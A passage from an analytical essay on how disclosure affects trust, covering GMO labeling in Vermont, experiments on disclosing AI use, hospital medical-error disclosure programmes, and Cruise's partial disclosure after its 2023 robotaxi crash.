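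Other figures suggest the public is less discerning. By 2026 only 50 per cent of Americans trusted the CDC, according to Harvard Chan School's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*, and approval of the federal health agencies' work split along party lines. Trust in state health agencies also fell from 80 to 66 per cent in a single year, and trust in local ones from 82 to 70 per cent, although the CDC, not the state or local agencies, had rewritten its page on autism. Some people were evidently judging the CDC by what it said. Others seem to have lost trust in every public health agency because of what one had done, like the participants Eiser and White describe, who blamed doctors in general for one doctor's mistake.

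## Labels that say how something was made: genetically engineered food and AI-assisted work

Some disclosures describe how a product was made rather than a harm, such as a side effect that health authorities report. People have to work out for themselves whether the way it was made matters. When Vermont made companies label genetically engineered food, opposition to the technology fell there compared with the rest of the United States. But in most experiments on disclosing AI use, people trusted the discloser less.

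### Vermont's food labels

Genetic engineering alters a crop's genes directly, often to help it resist pests or disease. Scientists widely believe the resulting food is safe to eat, but many consumers are less convinced. From 1 July 2016, Vermont required packages of this food to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering". It was the first state to put such a law into effect. A federal law overrode it within a month, but the labels stayed on many packages for months afterwards.

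Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey responses from before and after the labels appeared. Like Jain and Lorgelly in their study of the vaccine pauses, they used difference-in-differences. On five-point scales, where a higher number means more opposition or concern, Vermont's average fell from 3.854 to 3.617, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.229 to 3.273. The estimated effect of the labels is therefore

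(3.617 − 3.273) − (3.854 − 3.229) ≈ −0.28.

The study's headline result, a 19 per cent fall in opposition, comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels, so the model in effect assumes it would have kept rising, and estimates a fall of 0.594 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divide that by 3.077, the level the model predicts with labels. Dividing by the predicted level without labels would give 16 per cent. The simple comparison gives only about 7 per cent.

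The separate surveys make the effect look less secure:

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost back to its 2014 level. Much of the estimated effect depends on the unusually high opposition in March 2016, and without that survey the simple estimate shrinks to about 0.15 points. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed genetically modified ingredients in the food supply, while other Americans said how concerned they were that such food was a health hazard. The method removes a constant difference between the questions, but not one that changes over time,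 as it could if a news story affected people's health worries more than their general opposition.

So the evidence that labels reduced opposition is fairly weak, though it counts against the fear that labeling would cause a large and lasting backlash. The study measured acceptance of a technology, not trust in the companies that sell it.

### Control, or a warning?

Opposition may have fallen because labels give people a sense of control. Lack of control was part of Slovic's dread dimension, and a shopper who can identify engineered food can avoid it. Labels might also reassure people that companies have nothing to hide. In Purdue University's announcement of the study, written by Wallheimer, Lusk suggested that shoppers who see the label on a brand they already trust may conclude that the ingredients are all right.

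Kolodinsky and Lusk didn't test any of these explanations. They asked Vermonters whether they had sought or noticed information about genetic engineering, and found no significant difference after the labels appeared. They cite this as evidence that a publicity campaign did not cause the change. But it may also mean that few people read the labels, unless respondents didn't count a few words on a packet as information.

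Critics of mandatory labels feared that shoppers would take them as warnings, and some experiments support this. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* describes a study by Lefebvre and colleagues in which labels disclosing genetic modification reduced people's intention to buy a product and the price they would pay, especially for animal products. Among the college students the paper itself studied, however, the labels made no significant difference to food choices, even for those who noticed them and believed such food was dangerous. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* notes that most studies find people will pay significantly less for genetically modified food than for ordinary food, despite the lack of evidence that it harms health.

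These findings can be consistent with Vermont's. Someone can choose the unlabelled tomato sauce and still become less opposed to genetic engineering, because the label made the choice possible. Experiments on what people would pay measure their preference between products, while the Vermont survey measured their opposition to having genetically modified ingredients in the food supply.

### Admitting the use of AI

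*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on whether people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Trust fell in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

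Gentler wording did not prevent trust from falling. It fell even when the discloser had used AI only for proofreading, or said that a human had reviewed the result. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory also made no difference. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI, for instance by running the work through an AI detector.

People who hear nothing about AI will often assume that a human did all the work. So when people trust a discloser less than someone who kept quiet, they may simply dislike the AI use. To see how they respond to honesty, we have to compare a discloser with someone whose AI use was exposed, and in that comparison the discloser is trusted more. This advantage may be partly a reward for candour and partly a punishment for the other person's concealment.

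As with accidents, concealment can still preserve more trust than disclosure when exposure is unlikely. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24, concealment loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below two in three. The 24-point figure is made up, but exposure is often unlikely in practice. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM or Human?* that even readers with expertise in machine learning could not reliably tell which research abstracts a language model had written or edited.

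In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use lowered trust. Ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. They also considered him less committed and less authentic, and his way of working less typical. In written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, people complained that she was "taking the easy route" or wasn't paying attention to the candidates herself.

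### What news readers want and how they react

*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a 2025 report from Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, cites the group's earlier finding that 94 per cent of people want journalists to disclose AI use. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland then added AI disclosure labels to real stories and invited readers to fill in a survey. Of those who did, 42 per cent said the label made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 per cent said it made them more likely to. Readers with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to respond.

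Trusting News and Benjamin Toff, a journalism researcher, found smaller effects in two experiments. In the first, 3,995 Americans read a story from an invented news organisation. Labels disclosing that journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents slightly lowered trust in the organisation. A label disclosing that AI had written the first draft had no statistically significant effect, although drafting is a much larger contribution than transcription. In the second experiment, which used two real news brands and 2,008 people, labels on AI-assisted summaries and translations had no significant effect either. But when readers had to hover over an icon to see the translation label, only 26 per cent noticed it.

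In the first of these experiments, readers had more confidence in the organisation when the label also explained how and why journalists had used AI and mentioned human review, though their confidence was highest when there was no label or the label stated that no AI was used. By contrast, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 40 people, found that detailed labels lowered trust and willingness to subscribe, while one-line labels left both about the same. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed labels.

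The wording may explain part of the conflict. One of the short labels in the laboratory study mentioned only "an extra layer" of AI editing just before publication. The detailed label said that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking, so its readers learned about more AI use as well as more about the safeguards. The study had only 40 participants, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

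Prajod and colleagues also measured how often participants checked an article's source, which is a more useful measure than trust. Participants could use tokens, which they believed were limited, to see the source. They did this more often after a one-line label than after no label, and most often after a detailed label. The labels therefore prompted the kind of checking that O'Neill recommends.

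Other recent results are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese that found similar penalties for using AI in news work, but also an advertising study that found both positive and negative effects. In Akpinar's experiment, 69 readers rated research abstracts, either knowing or guessing how much AI had contributed. They rated abstracts written by people and edited by AI above purely human ones, and fully AI-written ones lowest. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that disclosure in this experiment resolved readers' suspicions and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy.

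### Companies that promise to explain their AI

People respond much better to openness as a general policy. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to rate invented AI companies. Each description had five features, such as how open the company was and whether it listened to customers, and each feature had a good, middling and bad version. A company with the bad version of everything got about 2.9 points. The good versions added the following:

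| Feature | Points added |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Makes AI that works in many complex environments, not only standard ones | 0.14 |
| Trains on a small, specially designed data set instead of a small public one | 0.02 (not significant) |

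Prissé and colleagues conclude that transparency matters far more to people than technical performance does. But participants only read a sentence saying that the company provided full explanations. They never saw the explanations, so they could not know whether these were true, clear or alarming. The sentence about performance did not mention how often the AI failed, so its small effect doesn't show that people would ignore an error rate. Participants also rated 40 of these descriptions in a row, which draws attention to whatever changes from one to the next, and "provides no explanations" would sound bad to almost anyone in such a list.

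In *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms*, Park and Yoon (2025) varied how transparent a company was about its algorithm and how much the issue mattered to participants. People with a generally negative attitude to AI tended to trust the company less, but transparency weakened this link, especially when the issue mattered a lot to them. *Beyond the code*, their earlier experiment with 537 people, found that signs of transparency improved users' view of the company.

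These experiments show that people like a company to be open. Neither gave participants bad news, so they don't show whether a promise of openness would protect an AI company when it admits a failure. Someone can want newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, as 94 per cent did, and still trust a particular story less after reading the disclosure.

### Why the results differ

The findings on food and AI differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Kolodinsky and Lusk tracked attitudes to a technology over three years, while Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person immediately after a disclosure. The first study would have missed any drop in Vermonters' trust in food companies after the labels appeared, and the second would have missed that students might get used to AI grading after a term.

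The labels also imply different things. Few people see traditionally bred maize in their soup as a sign of the company's respect for them. But students expect a professor to read their essays, and a dismissed worker may expect the boss to write the dismissal letter, so disclosing AI use there suggests a lack of effort, which matters to people even if the work is good. A disclosure that reveals nothing unexpected may have no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, a plain label identifying an AI system as AI didn't change what people thought of it.

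What people assume when there is no label matters too. Take a client who would give human work a trust rating of H and AI-assisted work a lower rating of A, and who thinks there is a probability q that a given unlabelled piece is AI-assisted. Before any disclosure, the client's trust is (1 − q)H + qA. Disclosing AI use lowers it to A, a loss of

(1 − q)(H − A).

If H is 80 and A is 60, a client who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI was used will lower their trust by 18 points after disclosure. A client who already thinks it 90 per cent likely will lower it by only 2, and a little extra trust for honesty could produce a net gain. That may be why Akpinar's readers responded well to disclosure, since the researchers had asked the group without labels to guess how much AI was involved.

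Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. By the calculation above, it could also shrink because people suspect everyone of using AI, even if they never come to like AI-assisted work. The suspicious client would then give unlabelled work 62 points instead of 80, even when it was done entirely by a person, so people who do all their own work would have a reason to label it as human-made.

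Requiring everyone to disclose might help by making disclosure seem less like a confession. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when it was compulsory, so compulsion alone can't explain why Vermont's result was different.

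Choice is another possible explanation. Shoppers in Vermont could put a labelled product back, but students usually can't ask for a different grader. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, reports that news readers suggested labels that would give them more control, with details available on request and explicit "no AI" labels. To test whether choice matters, researchers could tell two groups of students that their professor uses AI for grading, and offer only one group a human grader. If having a choice reassures people, trust should fall less in that group, even among students who decline the offer.

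### Were the changes warranted?

The fall in Vermont's opposition, if real, probably moved people's beliefs about health closer to the scientific evidence. But the label gave no evidence of safety, because the law required the same words on safe and harmful engineered foods. Any reassurance from the words alone was therefore unwarranted, even if it led people to the right conclusion. Shoppers who discovered that they had eaten such food for years without falling ill had slightly better grounds for reassurance, though their experience could rule out only obvious, rapid harm. People who opposed genetic engineering because of its effects on farming or the environment had no reason to change their minds.

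The loss of trust in people who use AI is harder to judge, because whether it is warranted depends on what they are trusted to do. A student who relied on the professor to read the essay personally can reasonably trust the professor less after learning that this may not have happened. A client who only wants a good logo can judge the logo by looking at it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) makes a similar point about images on social media. A viewer who trusts a picture less as a record of real events after learning how it was made may be responding correctly, in which case the disclosure has worked as intended.

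News lies somewhere in between. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency around using AI needs to be specific to maintain trust* describes an experiment in which 1,483 people read AI-generated articles. Those who saw an AI label trusted the publisher less, although they judged the articles just as accurate and fair. Their lower trust can be reasonable, because a reader can't detect an invented fact by reading carefully, so how a publisher produces its articles is evidence about whether the next one will be accurate. How much trust readers should withdraw depends on how many more errors, if any, AI-assisted articles contain than ordinary ones. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors in a large sample of both and repeat the count as the models improve.

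Even where some loss of trust is reasonable, disclosure by only one side can distort comparisons, as it did between the two invented AI companies. If two equally skilled designers both use AI and only one discloses it, the 20 per cent penalty leads a client to trust the less honest designer more.

A label is more useful when it gives people something to check. In the experiment with 1,483 readers, adding a list of the article's sources offset the loss of trust in the publisher. That is encouraging only if the sources were good and readers' trust would have fallen had they been bad, which the experiment did not test. A list that reassures people who never look at it would raise their trust without giving them a good reason for it.

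## Hospitals that tell patients about medical errors

A hospital that admits injuring a patient by mistake can be sued, so it risks more than a newsroom that labels an AI translation. Many American hospitals have therefore said as little as possible. UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026) calls this approach "deny-and-defend", in which administrators, on legal advice, tell clinicians to stop all contact with a patient or family who may have a grievance.

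*Content of Medical Error Disclosures* (Gallagher, 2004) noted that ethicists had long endorsed telling patients everything about an error, but doctors seemed to do so rarely. Doctors feared lawsuits, and many found the conversation hard to face. According to *The power and pain of words*, no policy supported disclosure in practice until 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes.

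### From error to apology in Michigan

Before 2001 the University of Michigan Health System typically handed each claim for compensation to a defence lawyer, and a committee eventually advised on whether to settle or go to trial. That July it began admitting fault and offering money when its own investigation found an error. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, describe how the full programme worked from February 2003:

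1. An employee, patient, relative or lawyer reports an injury.
2. Risk managers with clinical experience investigate, and deal with the patient's concerns while they collect the facts.
3. They tell the patient what they concluded, whether or not they found an error.
4. If there was an error, the health system admits it and offers compensation. If there was none, it explains why it thinks so and fights any claim vigorously.
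5. Staff use the findings to make care safer.

Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, add an apology to the fourth step and use an invented case to show why the conversation matters. A surgical team leaves a sponge inside a 75-year-old man. Hospital leaders tell him that the team wrongly recorded its sponge count as correct, apologise, and promise stricter counting. He replies that his surgeon has already blamed incompetent nurses. The leaders investigate again and find that the nurses were experienced, and that the surgeon had interrupted their count and refused them a minute to repeat it. They correct their account, and the man accepts a settlement. The leaders had believed their first account, and learned it was wrong only because they had told it to someone who could contradict it.

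### Fewer claims and lawsuits

Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before and after the change, using 1,131 claims that reached the health system between July 1995 and September 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Monthly liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
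| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Nearly all the savings came from lawsuits, which became rarer and cheaper. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, from 4.90 to 3.77 a month, but that change was not statistically significant.

The study had no comparison hospital, so it can't show that the programme caused any of this. Claims were falling across Michigan for much of the period, and a 1994 state law had already capped some damages. But the health system's claims rate was flat until July 2001 and then declined. Its actuaries had forecast a level rate, and the actual rate ended up more than 25 per cent lower. The statewide trend is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although the forecast was the health system's own and several of the study's authors worked there.

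Even if the programme did cause the fall, disclosure was only one part of the programme. The health system also offered compensation, tried to prevent injuries and refused to settle weak claims. It employed most of its doctors and usually settled in its own name, so a doctor who admitted a mistake was seldom listed in the national database of malpractice payments. A hospital that disclosed errors but offered no money, or didn't protect its doctors in this way, might get a different result.

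The study didn't measure trust either. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers may have become more willing to believe the health system when it denied an error because they had seen it admit others. If so, their trust was warranted, provided that the denials were accurate. Patients could still hire a lawyer and test a denial in court, which gave the health system a reason to be careful.

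Incident reports rose while lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Staff and others reported 2,660 incidents to risk management in the 2001 fiscal year and 15,650 in 2008. These reports covered any concern, including injuries that could have happened but didn't. Someone who judged the hospitals by the number of reports would have thought they had become almost six times as dangerous.

### Later evidence

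Six Massachusetts hospitals put 989 adverse events through a similar programme between 2013 and 2015. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems*, by Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, reports that only 5 per cent led to claims or lawsuits and that the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* compares that payment with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice suits in 2015. The comparison favours the programme, because patients who win in court may well have worse injuries.

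A better test is to compare hospitals that had a programme with similar hospitals that didn't. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison for four of the Massachusetts hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of them, and no trend worsened at any.

*Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) alleged three serious statistical flaws in this work. *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz* (2023), by four of the original researchers, called the critics' alternative method inappropriate and said it produced inaccurate output. The critics' response, *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), said the data agreement barred outside analysts from checking the results.

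Schultz and colleagues (2024) reviewed ways of reducing complaints and claims against doctors. They found only five studies of programmes like Michigan's and judged the evidence for all the methods they considered "very weak". Hospitals are adopting the programmes anyway. In May 2026 more than 5,000 American facilities had to state for the first time whether they had one. Thomas Gallagher, the physician who described the gap between principle and practice in 2004, told UW Medicine that most hospitals with one "are flying blind" about how well it works.

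### A forecast of more lawsuits

Before the Michigan results came out, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, modelled what would happen if hospitals routinely disclosed injuries. They concluded that the pressing question was how much litigation would grow, and that close scrutiny did not support predictions of fewer or cheaper lawsuits. They reasoned that most injured patients never learn that an error hurt them, and can't sue over it unless they find out.

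Suppose errors injure 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would find out on their own. If a quarter of those 200 sue, the hospital faces 50 lawsuits. It then starts telling everyone. Candour halves the rate of suing among the 200, but 1 in 20 of the other 800 now sue as well, and the total becomes

200 × 0.125 + 800 × 0.05 = 65.

With these invented numbers, disclosure reduces lawsuits only if fewer than 1 in 32 of the newly informed patients sue. So disclosure can increase the total number of lawsuits even when it makes each patient who knows about an error much less likely to sue.

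The forecast and the Michigan result can both be sound, partly because Michigan offered money. If offers of compensation meant that only 1 in 100 newly informed patients sued, those patients would add 8 lawsuits and the total would fall to 33. Michelle Mello, who worked on both the forecast and the Massachusetts studies, acknowledged this possibility in Relias Media's *'Full disclosure' approach to errors may be costly*. She said that in warranted cases, "people who otherwise might bring lawsuits would have an alternative".

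Michigan may also have told few patients about errors they didn't already suspect. The programme began with people who had already made claims. If it had later uncovered and paid for many hidden errors, the number of paid claims should have risen, but it fell by 40 per cent. Safer care could explain the fall, as could patients wanting only an explanation. Kachalia and colleagues accept that the fall may also raise the concern that staff did not disclose every error. The Michigan figures are therefore good evidence that being honest with people who already suspect a mistake need not cost a hospital more, but much weaker evidence that telling every injured patient would be cheap.

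### What people say they would do

Experiments can test the effect of candour separately from that of compensation. For *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors* (2004), Mazor, Simon and colleagues sent members of a New England health plan one of eight versions of a story. A doctor either failed to check for a penicillin allergy or monitored an epilepsy drug badly, and the result was either life-threatening or less serious. The doctor either accepted responsibility and apologised, or expressed regret without doing either. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 958 people responded.

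Full disclosure made people trust the doctor more and made them less inclined to find another one. It made them less likely to seek legal advice only when the error was a missed allergy and the result was life-threatening, one of the four combinations of error and outcome. People were generally more likely to seek legal advice when the harm was life-threatening, and many would have done so even after a full apology. Almost 99 per cent wanted to hear about errors, and 83 per cent favoured compensation if an error caused harm.

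Other surveys also found that candour improves people's opinion of the doctor, but their results differ on whether it makes patients less likely to sue. In Lorens Helmchen's survey of 1,018 Illinois adults, disclosure doubled respondents' willingness to recommend the provider but had no detectable effect on whether they would sue, according to the trade publication McKnight's. AHRQ's *Most patients want doctors to disclose severe medical errors* reports a study of 394 emergency patients who were 35 per cent less likely to sue if the doctor was candid.

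*Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents using hypothetical cases in Korea* reports an experiment in which disclosure cut the odds that people would want to sue by 59% and multiplied the odds that they would return to the same doctor by 2.66. It also made the odds that they would judge the event to be an error 37% lower. If the doctors in these cases had made mistakes, disclosure made people more forgiving partly by making their judgments about whether an error had occurred less accurate.

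Partial disclosure seems to be common. Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025), in *Error disclosure*, had 102 trainee doctors record what they would say to a patient whose team had overlooked a worrying mammogram for a year. About 90 per cent apologised at some point, but only 58 per cent acknowledged that her diagnosis or care had been delayed. Lay raters scored trainees about half a point higher on a five-point scale if they accepted responsibility or admitted an error when the patient first asked about the mammogram. Saying that the team had missed the result made almost no difference by itself, perhaps because the raters already knew about it. A real patient would need that information, but might be just as impressed by a warm apology that left it out.

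Mazor's experiment has the same limit as the ones about nuclear plant managers, since everyone who read about the evasive doctor knew what he was avoiding. A real patient may suspect nothing, so a hospital that stays silent will often lose less trust than the experiment suggests.

Surveys of real patients have the opposite weakness, because the patients are not randomly assigned to disclosure. *Associations between organizational communication & patients' experience of prolonged emotional impact following medical errors* (Sokol-Hessner, 2025) cites an Australian study in which 68 per cent of patients who received open disclosure felt confident that they were in good hands, compared with 48 per cent of those who did not. A third of the patients who received disclosure were angry, compared with 56 per cent of the others. Disclosure may have caused these differences, but staff may also be more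 open about milder injuries and with patients who already like them.

### Does the risk of lawsuits justify silence?

Hospitals have reasonable grounds for saying little. Legal costs use up money that could pay for nurses, and a bad outcome is often nobody's fault. Healio (2017) reports that about 75 per cent of the adverse events in the Massachusetts programme were not due to error. A hospital that announced every adverse event as a possible mistake might attract lawsuits with no merit and frighten patients away from good doctors.

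This is a reason to investigate before assigning blame, as Michigan does, and to explain the cases in which nobody erred, but it doesn't justify hiding the cases in which somebody did. If Studdert and colleagues are right, silence saves money mainly because patients with good claims don't know that they have them. A larger saving then means that the hospital is keeping more people from compensation they are owed, and their trust in it is unwarranted. Internal reports of mistakes multiplied in Michigan, although a hospital might fear that openness would stop staff from making them.

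American Medical News (2010) reports that only 10 per cent of the people Helmchen surveyed thought their doctors would be "very likely" to disclose an error. Helmchen advised hospitals that disclose errors to "disclose them all" so that they earn a reputation for transparency. If a hospital admits only the mistakes a patient would have discovered anyway, its silence gives people no reason to think that no other mistakes occurred.

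### From a patient to the public

The hospital model applies almost unchanged to AI incidents with an identifiable victim, such as a customer whose files an agent deleted. The company can investigate, tell the customer what happened, apologise, and restore the files or pay for them. A public incident report is a poor substitute for talking to the customer directly.

Most people who read an AI company's incident report were not affected by the incident. A hospital owes its patient a duty of care, and it can adapt its explanation to the patient's questions and pay for further treatment. An AI company can't have this conversation with millions of readers, and it has no injury of theirs to repair. Readers also have less evidence that an apology is sincere, because they see only the words, while a patient may receive a fair offer along with the apology. A company could give readers something closer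 to that evidence by stating what it paid the people it harmed and what it changed, in enough detail for others to check.

Readers would also find it hard to contradict the company. The man with the sponge had talked to his surgeon and could have taken his medical records to another doctor. People outside an AI company usually can't see the logs that would show whether its account is complete, so someone independent has to examine them for the public.

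The legal risk may be greater for AI companies too. A hospital discloses errors privately and one at a time, whereas a company that publishes a fault in a widely used model informs everyone the fault may have harmed, their lawyers, and any interested state, such as California, which has sued OpenAI. This difference makes the 2007 forecast a better guide for AI companies than the Michigan figures. Confidential reporting like aviation's could reduce the risk, but it would give the public no new evidence about the company.

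## The Cruise robotaxi crash and the cost of partial disclosure

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, the taxi's operator. Cruise held nearly all the evidence about what its software had done, so regulators and the public depended on what it chose to show them. It told them about the collision within hours but rarely mentioned the dragging.

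### What the car did

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's conduct, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with some of Exponent's technical details removed.

The woman was crossing the road against a red light at about 9:29 p.m. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane. The Cruise car hit her there about three seconds later, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second after that, it started moving again with her underneath, and it reached 7.7 mph before its final stop. The Nissan's driver fled.

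Exponent found that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over, so it drove on. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others.

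### What Cruise told the press

Early news stories blamed Cruise's car and didn't mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives became preoccupied with correcting the story. "We are drowning," one wrote to a colleague. Staff showed journalists a slowed-down version of the video that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. They also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

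The staff who drafted that sentence shortly after midnight didn't know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director, Matt Wood, worked it out from the car's data and told colleagues. By 6:28 a.m. they had a 45-second video that showed it. Senior leaders then discussed whether to correct the company's public statement, and decided that editing it would damage their credibility. One employee described the leaders as leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the false sentence and the short video into the afternoon.

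The sentence was accurate for less than a tenth of a second. Like TEPCO's "core damage", it left people with a false belief that the company could easily have corrected. Cruise also told the press that the Nissan had hit the woman first, which was true and important, and made the public's understanding of the crash more accurate. But journalists who heard only that had no reason to ask what the Cruise car did next.

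On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to reply, and Forbes published the claim the next day. Cruise's head of communications had argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024). Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day it lost its permits.

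### What it told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In notes for one of these meetings, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody from Cruise raised it in any of the meetings.

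| Who | What happened on 3 October | How the rest came out |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video kept cutting out, and Wood once paused it at the impact and didn't restart it | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but its written reports left out the dragging until 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video over a bad connection; officials recalled one that ended at the first stop | Another agency told the DMV, and Cruise supplied the video on 13 October |
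| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played smoothly, as many as six times; officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | They learned at the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A Cruise employee phoned and didn't mention the dragging; the two sides dispute whether he offered to show the video | On 19 October Cruise sent the video, with a written account that mentioned pulling over but not dragging |

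Insurance Journal reports that two people familiar with the video thought the dragging was easy to miss. But two Cruise employees who first saw it at the meeting with the city noticed at once that the car had started moving again, and one compared it to a "jolt of lightning". So the full video could prompt the right questions if viewers saw it clearly. Cruise knew that viewers at NHTSA had not. A company lawyer wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and expected questions once NHTSA had the full version.

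Sending the video gave NHTSA something it could check, which is what O'Neill asks of disclosure, but Cruise would have done better to add a sentence saying what the video showed. NHTSA's rules also required a written description of events after the crash. Cruise had left the first two reports largely to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he submitted the first one.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The best argument for the first finding is that Cruise showed the full video to some agencies on the first day, and any of them could have told the others. But one employee had heard that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

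In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement doesn't prove that everyone at the meetings meant to deceive. But it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the investigation Cruise had paid for.

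### Penalties for the crash and for the omission

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) lists the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it as separate grounds for suspension. The DMV said that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that the omission had made it harder to judge whether the vehicles were safe.

| Date | Consequence | Reason |
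|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 driving systems | The cars could pull over after a collision when they should stay still |
| 20 June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from the CPUC | Withheld information |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports |
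| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to NHTSA |

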